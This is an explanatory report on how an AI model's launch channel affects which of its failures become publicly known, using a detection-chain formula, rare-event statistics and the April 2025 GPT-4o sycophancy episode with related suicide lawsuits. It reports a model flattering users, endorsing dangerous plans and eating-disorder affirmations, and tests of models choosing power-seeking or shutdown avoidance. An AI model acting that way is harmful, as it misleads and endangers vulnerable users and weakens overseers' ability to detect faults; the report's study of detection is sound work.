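# How a model's first launch channel affects which of its failures become known

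## The four launch channels and what counts as a failure

An AI model's launch channel is the route by which it first reaches people outside the team that built it. The company can put the model in an app that anyone may open, sell access to programmers, sign contracts with businesses, or admit only researchers and selected partners. People who come by different routes bring different tasks, agree to different terms, leave different records, and have different reasons to speak up when something goes wrong. The choice of first channel may therefore affect which of the model's failures become known.

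In this report, the provider is the company that trains the model and serves it. An operator is a business or developer that builds the model into its own product or workflow. The end user is the person who uses that product, and the provider may not know who that is. Anthropic, the provider of the Claude models, distinguishes the same three parties in the constitution it wrote to guide the models' conduct: Anthropic itself, operators who build on its API (application programming interface, a connection through which one program sends requests to another) and end users.

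### The four channels

The table compares the channels. Its last column is based on the terms of two providers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Zero data retention (ZDR) is a contract term under which the provider discards prompts and outputs after processing each request.

| Channel | Who gets access | Tasks | Contract | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Anyone who signs up | Whatever the person brings, from work or from home | The provider's standard terms | The provider stores chats until the user deletes them |
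| Developer API | Developers and firms with an account; end users arrive through their products | Whatever the operator's product does | Commercial terms and a usage policy, with ZDR for approved customers | The provider keeps up to 30 days of traffic by default; the operator keeps what it chooses |
| Enterprise contract | A customer's staff | The customer's own business | An agreement with the whole company, with no training on its content by default | Chats sit in the customer's workspace, where its administrators can read them |
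| Restricted access | Researchers, partners and vetted organizations | Usually a stated purpose, such as finding security holes | Conditions of entry that the provider sets | Terms vary by program; 30 days by default for Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 |

Nobody can check a failure later if it left no record. Records of consumer chats can last a long time. Under Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a chat stays in the user's history until the user deletes it, and the company then clears it from its back-end systems within 30 days. If automated systems flag the chat as a breach of the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years. If a user presses the thumbs-down button, the record of that feedback lasts five years, so it can remain long after the chat is deleted.

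API records are kept for less time. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default, according to its developer documentation. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* also gives a 30-day period for API inputs and outputs, with exceptions. OpenAI grants zero data retention (ZDR) only on approval, and the customer becomes responsible for ensuring that its users follow OpenAI's policies. The customer may then hold the only record of a failure, if it kept one. These terms are still changing. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI was testing a way to detect misuse across related requests while keeping ZDR.

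In an enterprise workspace, the employer can look at employees' chats. OpenAI tells administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise that chats stay in a user's account until the user deletes them, unless the employer sets a retention period of at least 90 days. OpenAI also gives these customers workspace logs and metadata, which they can connect to their legal and security tools. A clause in OpenAI's privacy policy, reproduced on the website ConductAtlas, lets administrators of a business account access a user's content.

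Restricted access is defined by whom the provider lets in, and those people often use the same API as everyone else. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, for example, is for vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists who have applied through a verification program. Choosing its early users gives the provider leverage over them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors would not fear losing it if they shared unflattering outputs.

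### Which channel came first

Providers have chosen different first channels for their models. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, holding back the larger ones while it and outside partners studied the risks. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) lists what OpenAI feared: fake news, impersonation by email, and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI called its method staged release, which means widening access in steps and using each step to look for problems. In June 2020, it kept GPT-3 on its own servers and opened an API in private beta to approved customers, whose applications had to pass a review before going live. OpenAI (2020) reasoned that it could adjust access to an API if harmful uses turned up, but could not do so with an open-source model. ChatGPT went straight to consumers in November 2022. On April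 7, 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting security holes, only to members of a program it described in *Claude Project Glasswing*. The members were eleven outside launch partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) relayed the company's explanation that the software industry needed time to prepare. Anthropic did not plan to make the preview generally available, meaning open to any customer in a supported country, but in June it extended the program to about 150 more organizations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

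In those cases one channel clearly came first, but many models now launch in several channels on the same day. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol simultaneously in ChatGPT Work, its coding tool Codex and its API on November 17, 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Anthropic offers *Claude Fable 5.2* to individual subscribers, to business teams, and to developers directly and through three cloud companies.

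A model's "first" channel can mean the earliest one or the one with the most use. Release dates don't identify a first channel for GPT-6.2, and which channel has the most use depends on how use is measured. A chat product will probably have the most users, but a modest number of developers running coding agents for hours could account for more of the text the model reads and writes than a great many people asking short questions.

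A failure in a newly launched product may come from a different model. Anthropic explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the two products share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, which is why Anthropic can sell it to everyone. When those safeguards flag a question, a less capable Claude model often answers instead. A Fable customer who gets a poor reply about a virus may therefore have found a fault in the less capable model, while a vetted laboratory that asked Mythos the same question would have tested the new one.

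### An access scale, and what it leaves out

Irene Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, placed the ways of releasing a generative model on a scale with six levels of access:

1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system.
2. Gradual or staged: the developer widens access over time.
3. Hosted: people use the model through an interface on the provider's servers, and can do little beyond typing in and reading what comes out.
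4. Cloud-based or API: outsiders have more room for research and can sometimes adapt the model.
5. Downloadable: outsiders get the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.
6. Fully open: outsiders get everything, training data and code as well.

In Solaiman's levels of access, a consumer app is hosted access and a developer API is the fourth level. An enterprise contract has no level of its own, since a business may buy either kind of service. Restricted access corresponds to what Solaiman calls gating, which limits who can use a model and can be combined with hosting, an API or downloads. It can also be the first step of a staged release. Downloadable and fully open models fall outside the four channels because the provider has no service to monitor once people run a model on their own machines, and Solaiman warns that misuse of such models is difficult to track. GPT-2 fits only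 partly, because the sizes OpenAI had released were downloads and only the sizes it held back were under restricted access.

The scale ranks models by how open they are, and that order can differ from a ranking by who can see their failures. It places ChatGPT one level below GPT-3's API. This order makes sense for studying a model's workings. OpenAI had not released the sizes of the GPT-3 models, but outsiders worked them out through the API with a testing tool from the research group EleutherAI. For noticing faults in everyday use, ChatGPT should rank above the API, at least for these two launches, because the API was first limited to approved customers while anyone could sign up for ChatGPT. The scale also puts consumer apps and enterprise workspaces at the same hosted level, even though an employer can read the chats in a workspace.

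Solaiman built the scale to weigh the concentration of power against the control of risk, and it credits openness with making audits easier. Her later work bears more directly on who encounters a model's faults. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates making a system available from making it accessible. Accessibility depends on computing resources and cost, ease of use, and whether the system suits a person's needs, such as their language. An easy interface brings in people without technical training, some of them malicious. It can also hide content filters that sit on top of the model and distort people's impression of its performance, so a fault seen in an app may come from the filter. Solaiman's talk on the paper, *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (2025), added that supporting a less common language opens a model to a whole population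 whose use of it is hard to monitor. More people can then encounter a fault without the provider being any better able to notice it.

### Misbehavior, misuse and harm

The word "failure" covers three things that people often confuse. The first is misbehavior, in which the model acts against what its user or provider wanted without anyone trying to cause it. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that early testers of the two models had encountered unproductive loops and tasks that ended prematurely. OpenAI believed that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, so it is unclear how much of the complaint applied to the version customers received.

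Misuse is the use of a model for a purpose its provider forbids. The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck on January 1, 2025 had worked on his plan with ChatGPT. Solaiman raised this case to show how a simple text box lets a wider range of people use a model.

Harm is damage to a person, an organization or society, whatever the cause. Solaiman and colleagues point to deepfake apps that people, including minors, have used to make intimate images of others without consent. That harm came from misuse, and the image model may have worked as its makers intended. Harm can also come from ordinary use. When OpenAI launched its API, it acknowledged that the models had biases that would show in their text, so a recruiter who used one in good faith to summarize job applications could have put an applicant at a disadvantage. A failure can also be harmless, as when an agent deletes the wrong file in a test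 folder.

The provider, the operator, the end user or the outside public might notice any of these failures. The provider can see patterns across many customers if it keeps the records. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, with exceptions for some zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers. It argued in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that its classifiers can detect espionage and data-extortion campaigns only by analyzing many requests together. But a provider will seldom learn from its logs whether anyone followed the model's advice, or whether the model's code broke something a week later.

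An operator is better placed to find that out, though only for its own product. An end user sees a single conversation but is often the only person who knows what the model was supposed to do, so users are hard to replace as witnesses to misbehavior. The public, meaning journalists, outside researchers, bystanders and victims, sees only what spreads beyond the conversation, as when the subject of a deepfake sees the picture but not the prompt. When anyone can try a model, though, the public can find problems very quickly. Meta put up a demo of its language model Galactica in 2022 and, as Solaiman recounts, took it down within three days, after people pointed out risks such as disinformation.

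The launch channel determines which of these observers are present at the start. Someone who uses a consumer app deals with the provider without an operator in between and can show the result to anyone. An enterprise workspace has an operator with extensive logs and hardly any outsiders who see the output. With an API, the end user may not know which company's model gave the bad answer, and the provider may not know that the end user exists. Under restricted access, the public sees almost nothing except what the provider and its chosen partners publish.

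## How a failure gets from occurrence to public knowledge

A failure becomes public only if several things happen in turn. Someone uses the model in a situation where it can fail, and it fails. A record of the failure reaches a person able to judge it, that person sees that something went wrong, and somebody tells the public. These steps make up the detection chain, and a simple product gives the number of failures that get all the way through:

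K = N × p × t × r × q

- K is the expected number of publicly known failures of one kind.
- N is the number of interactions in which that failure could occur.
- p is the rate at which it occurs in them.
- t is the chance that a record of the failure reaches someone able to judge it.
- r is the chance that this person recognizes it as a failure.
- q is the chance that someone then reports it publicly.

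Multiplying the chances works because each one applies only to the failures that got past the previous step. A channel's total is the sum of K calculated separately for each kind of failure, since averages can hide differences between kinds. For example, a company that kept perfect records of trivial errors and none of serious ones would have a fairly high average t.

K counts every occurrence, but a public list of incidents may not. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as an unsolved problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

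### What the launch channel changes

The launch channel affects N most directly, because different customers bring different tasks. A coding agent sold to businesses rarely discusses grief, so it has few chances to handle the subject badly, and a companion chatbot can't delete a production database because it has no access to one.

The launch channel changes t through contracts and through the number of firms between the model and the person affected. A provider that has agreed to zero data retention may have no record at all. Elsewhere, Sidhu and colleagues point out, cloud companies, downstream developers and partner firms can each hold some of the signs of an incident while none of them sees everything. Automated monitoring only partly fills the gap. They cite Yan and colleagues (2025), who found that people, not monitors, had reported 38.3% of production incidents in generative AI cloud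 services.

Consumer chats provide some evidence on r. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examined 100,000 English-language conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users had received free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, labeled the conversations and found some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of the failures the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, in 12% the user reacted clearly, and the rest were mixed. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where many users are experts and can check the result, so r probably varies with the task and therefore with the channel.

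Many users may have noticed the fault and left, so the 79% does not measure how many failures users missed. Most of the conversations were one question and one answer, which left no later turn for a complaint. In longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. Potts and Sudhof also put 2,000 of the single questions to four newer models, and the failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but that finding is weak because no user saw the new answers.

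The value of q differs between channels. A person who gets an alarming reply on their own phone can post it within a minute. An employee who watches an agent wreck a customer's database may be bound by confidentiality, and the employer has little reason to disclose the accident. Even within one channel, q varies because journalists report some kinds of failure more readily than others.

The value of p depends on the product and its users as well as on the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from the research lab of the security company APIsec, argues that a measured harm rate also depends on how testers prompt the model and what they score as harm. In a working product, operators write system prompts (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message), connect tools, and add safeguards. Fable and Mythos, which use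 the same model behind different safeguards, should differ in how often they give dangerous answers about viruses. The mix of requests also affects p. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 language models would consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and the estimates varied substantially with both the prompts and the model.

### A worked example

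Suppose a coding agent deletes data without permission in 1 of every 10,000 sessions, no matter who uses it. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Invented numbers | Consumer app | Businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions (N) | 50,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Failure rate (p) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Failures (N × p) | 5 | 500 |
| Record reaches someone able to judge it (t) | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| That person recognizes the failure (r) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
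| Someone reports it publicly (q) | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| t × r × q | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Expected known failures (K) | 1 | 0.5 |

The businesses suffer a hundred times as many deletions as the consumer app's users, but the public should expect to hear of half as many. The comparison is even more misleading per session. The app has one known case per 50,000 sessions and the businesses have one per 10 million, so the app looks 200 times as dangerous, although the agent is equally reliable in both places. K is only an average, so the actual number of known cases may differ from it. If the cases arise independently, there is a 37% chance that the public hears of no deletions in the app and a 61% chance that it hears of none in the businesses.

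Some failures occur only in long emotional conversations, such as when a model gradually comes to agree with a user's delusion. If this happened in 1 in 100,000 such conversations (an invented rate), ten million of them in a consumer app would produce 100 cases on average. Businesses might have only 2,000 such conversations, which would produce an average of 0.02 cases. Better records or more candor from the businesses would make no difference, because they would almost certainly have no cases to report. A provider that sold only to businesses could truthfully say it had never seen this failure.

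Counts of reports therefore cannot rank channels by safety unless someone also estimates the other factors. Public health researchers have long made such estimates. A case of food poisoning enters US statistics only if the sick person sees a doctor and gives a specimen, a laboratory tests for the right germ and finds it, and the result reaches the health authorities. *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* (Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many cases are missed. It starts from almost equal counts for two bacteria, 811 illnesses a year from *Clostridium perfringens* and 779 from invasive *Listeria*, but after correction the estimates are 889,000 and 1,250. The *C. perfringens* estimate is very uncertain, partly because it uses a correction factor borrowed from *Salmonella*, but even the bottom of its 90% interval (19,300 to 3.1 million) is 15 times the *Listeria*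 estimate.

Severity accounts for much of the difference, since invasive *Listeria* puts most patients in the hospital. Severity also matters within a single disease. Scallan Walter and colleagues estimated that there were about 39 *Salmonella* infections in the population for each confirmed one, but only 1.5 hospitalizations for each one counted. If AI failures follow the same pattern, the public record will be far more complete for dramatic failures than for quiet ones. Nobody has published comparable correction factors for the four launch channels.

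Drug regulators are wary of raw reports for the same reason. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance tells companies not to calculate a side effect's frequency from the rate of spontaneous reports. If the side effect never appeared in the trials, the guidance recommends calculating its frequency from the number of patients studied.

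### What a clean test can show

Under the rule of three, if an event has not happened in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) sets out the rule for surgeons reporting operations with no complications.

If a failure has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a value close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were any higher, the chance of seeing at least one failure in the n trials would be more than 95%.

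If 50,000 test sessions show no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/50,000, or 6 in 100,000. If the public then uses the model for 100 million sessions a day, the test result is consistent with up to 6,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but 50,000 sessions are too few to tell.

The bound also assumes that the testers would have noticed and reported the failure every time it occurred. If they would have noticed and reported only one occurrence in five, the bound is five times higher, or 30 in 100,000. A lack of reports from customers who rarely report problems is therefore weak evidence that the failure is rare, even after many sessions.

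Kaur calculates how much a clean run, one that finds no failures, should shift the odds between a given harm rate and half that rate. With 520 prompts, the size of a well-known safety benchmark, a clean run cuts the odds of a 1% rate over a 0.5% rate nearly fourteenfold. For 0.1% over 0.05%, it multiplies the odds by only 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. Below a rate of roughly 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts cannot halve the odds of the higher rate. Small tests are therefore good for ruling out common failures but nearly useless for ruling out rare ones.

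These calculations apply to a failure that someone has thought to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for putting an upper bound on the chance that the next session will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The method updates the bound after every session, and its guarantee holds even if the developer keeps checking the bound and stops testing as soon as it looks low enough. The rule of three lacks this guarantee because it assumes a number of trials fixed in advance.

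They tried the method on about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions, using an AI judge to describe the failures, and grouped these into 538 categories. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. That is a lot of testing for a modest assurance, although coarser categories would have required fewer sessions.

### Why fifty partners tell less than fifty thousand users

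The rule of three requires independent trials, and sessions at one company are not independent because they share a system prompt, a set of tools, a code base and often the same few employees. If the agent works in that setup once, it will probably work there again, so the thousandth session provides less new evidence than the first.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sessions per partner and ρ is the correlation between sessions at the same partner. Dividing the number of sessions by the design effect gives the effective sample, the number of independent sessions that would be equally informative. Suppose 50 partners run 1,000 similar sessions each with no failures, and ρ is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.05, or about 51, so the 50,000 sessions are as informative as about 980 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure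 rate becomes 3/980, or about 0.3%. At 100 million sessions a day, that means up to about 300,000 failures a day, compared with 6,000 without the correction.

The next table spreads the same 50,000 clean sessions over more partners, again with an invented correlation of 0.05.

| Partners | Sessions each | Design effect | Effective sample | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 51 | 980 | 0.3% |
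| 500 | 100 | 6 | 8,400 | 0.036% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 1.45 | 34,500 | 0.009% |
| 50,000 | 1 | 1 | 50,000 | 0.006% |

Collecting more sessions from the original 50 partners would barely help, because at this correlation their effective sample cannot exceed 50/0.05, or 1,000. A provider that wants a tighter bound needs more partners, preferably ones unlike those it already has.

The weak point of the correction is ρ, because a test without failures contains no information about how failures cluster. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* (Garcia, Gregorich and colleagues, 2017) reports no harm from 10,249 varnish treatments given to 2,424 children. Repeat treatments of one child were not independent, since some children might be more sensitive than others, and the researchers could not estimate the correlation from zero events. They instead calculated the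 bound for three assumed correlations, which gave 0.035% at 0, 0.092% at 0.5 and 0.148% at 1. Each child had only about four treatments, so the assumption could change the bound by a factor of about four at most. With 1,000 sessions per partner, the assumption matters far more. A ρ of 0.01 would give a bound of 0.07%, and a ρ of 0.2 would give 1.2%.

### Forecasting rare behavior from a small sample

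A test that records only whether each answer was good or bad doesn't measure how likely a bad answer was. If a query produces a bad answer one time in a thousand, a tester who asks it once will nearly always get a good one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, estimated each query's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. It used these estimates to forecast how the highest elicitation probability would rise as the number of queries grew.

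The method has three steps:

1. Convert each query's elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score above it. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reason to expect the points to fall roughly on a straight line.
3. Fit the line and extend it. A test of 1,000 queries covers the one-in-a-thousand query, and the extended line gives a forecast for the one-in-100,000 query.

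The main experiment concerned misuse. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, a version of Claude wrote 100,000 queries asking how to make it. The researchers used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries as the test and forecast how bad the worst query would be in a simulated deployment of 10,000 to 90,000. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error before a launch, and the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the test queries.

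Most forecasts were within tenfold, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so a minority must have missed by a very wide margin. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a line through only ten points is sensitive to which queries are in the test. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. A smaller experiment checked sampled answers for useful instructions, and the forecasts remained accurate.

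Another of their experiments more closely resembles the situation of a provider whose customers build their own products. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in sales, medicine and other fields. They used these prompts when giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Here p depends on the operator in the sense that the worst system prompt in a large set could be much worse than any in a small one. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 on questions where no system prompt in the test had made that choice more likely than not. A provider most needs a forecast in those cases, because its own test appears to show no problem. A model may also act differently on a real task than its multiple-choice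 answers suggest.

Estimating the probability that a query elicits a failure can take a great many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) needed fewer because they sampled answers from a deliberately unsafe model and reweighted them to match the model under test. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 for a given query. A provider using this method still has to know which queries people will send.

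Jones and colleagues make the strong assumption that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Their forecasts extrapolate only to a larger number of queries. They suggest that developers draw test queries from past usage or a small beta test. They acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people use models in new settings, but they did not study either effect. Their largest simulated deployments had hundreds of thousands of queries, so forecasts for billions of queries are also untested.

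The assumption is reasonable for a provider that moves from a small consumer beta to a large consumer launch, but doubtful for one that moves from 50 software companies to the general public. Li and colleagues offer a partial remedy: weighting each test session by how much more common its task will be in the new population. This requires that the provider know the ratio and that the ratio have an upper limit. A task that the companies never brought to the model has no sessions to weight, so if none of them ever had a long emotional conversation with it, neither weighting nor extrapolation can supply its failure rate in such conversations.

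## Consumer-first launches

A chat app reaches more people than any other channel, and they talk to it about whatever is on their minds. By the spring of 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Many wanted help with homework or email, but some, including children and people who were ill or lonely, confided in it for months, usually with nobody else in the conversation. Anyone who got a strange reply could also post it online. A consumer launch should therefore be much better at exposing faults that look bad in a screenshot than faults that develop slowly in private.

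OpenAI has long argued that wide use makes models safer. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), it wrote that laboratory work could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse a model, so the company should release systems to a steadily widening group and improve them along the way. That argument focused on misuse, but the best-documented consumer failure since then did not require any misuse, and the first users to try the faulty version liked it.

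### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and by the next day all users had it. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained the episode in two postmortems, a short one within days (*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*) and a longer one on May 2 (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

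The cause lay in the last stage of training. OpenAI first trains a model to imitate good answers, then has it write its own answers and scores them with several reward signals. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory of earlier chats made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

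The update went through four kinds of checks before launch.

| Check | What it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of test prompts on math, coding, chat and personality | Results generally looked good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by a malicious user, plus topics such as suicide and health | No test tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing | OpenAI's own experts talking with the model | Some felt that its behavior was slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy |
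| A/B test | A small number of users, with their thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like the new version |

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers there were studying emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the launch process. A few experts were uneasy, but the company launched because the numbers were favorable. It later called this the wrong decision.

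OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it. Over the weekend, users posted screenshots of ChatGPT applauding dangerous decisions, and the flattery became a meme, according to BusinessGhana's *Why ChatGPT became too sycophantic*. Some users ran small experiments. One pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations in praise of hunger, which ChatGPT supplied, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!* Several journalists contacted Willison about the story (Willison, 2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the problem on Sunday. Late that night the company changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

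The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI's tests before the launch had not caught the fault, but the company was watching usage data and feedback that weekend, so it might have caught it without the screenshots, though perhaps more slowly.

### Why approval could hide the fault

Sycophancy means giving people answers they like, so a test of whether people like the answers will tend to score it as an improvement. OpenAI made this problem worse in April 2025 by using thumbs data both to train the model and to evaluate it in an A/B test. A model trained toward thumbs-up ratings will do well in a test that counts them, so the result provides little independent evidence that anything else about the model is right.

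Averages can hide the fault even when the affected users object. As an invented example, suppose that 80% of users approve of the old version's answers. The new version raises this to 82% in ordinary chats, but in one chat in a thousand it endorses a dangerous plan. If every user in those rare chats disapproved, overall approval would still be 81.9%, and the A/B test would show a gain of almost two points. If those users were pleased to have their plan endorsed, the gain would be slightly larger.

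People also press the button seconds after reading an answer, while the results of acting on it, for example by quitting a job or stopping a medicine, may take weeks to appear. In its first postmortem, OpenAI conceded that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-down is still useful, since OpenAI observed that it usually means something went wrong. But a thumbs-up or silence is weak evidence that nothing went wrong, which fits Potts and Sudhof's finding that users gave no overt sign of trouble in most failed conversations.

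The screenshots probably worked because they showed ChatGPT's replies to people with no stake in the ideas being praised. A user may be inclined to agree when ChatGPT calls their business idea brilliant, but a stranger reading the same reply can see that the idea is terrible.

However, the public can notice only the failures that users post, and users tend to post absurd ones. The rollback restored an earlier GPT-4o, and the lawsuits described below allege that OpenAI had built excessive flattery into the model from its launch in May 2024. The death in the first of those cases occurred 13 days before the April update began, and OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused it. If the allegation about the design is right, the public noticed the exaggerated flattery within a weekend, after a milder form had drawn far less attention for eleven months.

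### How many vulnerable users there are

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the percentage of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress in their conversations. The technology news site The Decoder converted these percentages, given below, into numbers of people based on roughly 800 million weekly users.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
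|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and measured how often matching conversations occurred in real traffic. The main difficulty is that these conversations are so rare that even a tiny rate of false alarms can distort the estimate. OpenAI accepted some false alarms because a screening system strict enough to avoid them would miss many real cases. If the system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those mistakes alone would come to 0.05% of users, which is most of the 0.07% reported for psychosis and mania. OpenAI's post does not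 give the system's actual error rate.

The rows also overlap because one person can show several signs, so adding them up would overcount. They cover a single week, and the number of people affected over a year could be much larger. OpenAI called the estimates initial and warned that later ones might not be comparable, which will make it hard to tell from its figures whether the problem is growing. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. In any group of 800 million people, some will be psychotic or suicidal in a given week, and a person in crisis may turn to a chatbot because of the crisis.

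These figures help estimate N, the number of occasions on which the model could fail a vulnerable person, but not p, the rate at which it did. OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, had cut unsatisfactory answers in these areas by 65% to 80%, but it did not publish the original rate. A 65% cut would bring a 10% failure rate down to 3.5%, and a 1% rate down to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people in the suicide row had one such conversation a week, the model would give 42,000 bad answers a week at the higher of these reduced rates and 4,200 at the lower.

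OpenAI cautioned that the error rates in its own tests do not represent normal traffic. It tested the models on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, chosen because models tend to fail them. Its automated grader judged 92% of the updated model's answers satisfactory, compared with 27% for the previous GPT-5. The standard for an acceptable answer is also somewhat uncertain, since clinicians who judged answers agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

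Only the provider could have made these estimates, since nobody else holds the chats. For the same reason, nobody outside OpenAI can check them.

### Private conversations in court

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents searched for clues to why, as Futurism's *Don't Look Away* recounts, and on August 26 they sued OpenAI and Altman. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) quotes from months of his conversations with ChatGPT and alleges that the chatbot became his closest confidant, drew him away from his family, and gave him information about suicide methods when he asked.

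OpenAI had a record of these conversations long before his parents read them. The complaint, as quoted by Tech Policy Press, alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence, and tracked his decline without ever stopping it. An automated flag therefore completes the recognition step in the detection chain only if a person reviews it or the software can act on it.

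OpenAI denies responsibility and argued in a November 2025 court filing that Raine's full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). It also said that the chatbot told him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. In a blog post quoted by LexisNexis, OpenAI objected that the complaint used selected portions of the chats. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public has seen only the excerpts that each side chose to quote.

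More lawsuits followed on November 6, 2025, when the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed suits for six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The suits claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). The public learned of these cases much more slowly than of the April update.

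| Case | What happened | How the public learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Rollout began April 24, 2025 | Users' screenshots that weekend | 2 to 3 days |
| Adam Raine | Died April 11, 2025 | Lawsuit, August 26, 2025 | 4½ months |
| The seven November suits | Alleged harms from April 2025 on | Lawsuits, November 6, 2025 | Up to 7 months |
| Mathias Habib, 15 | Died in April 2026 | Lawsuit, announced October 16, 2026 | Almost 6 months |

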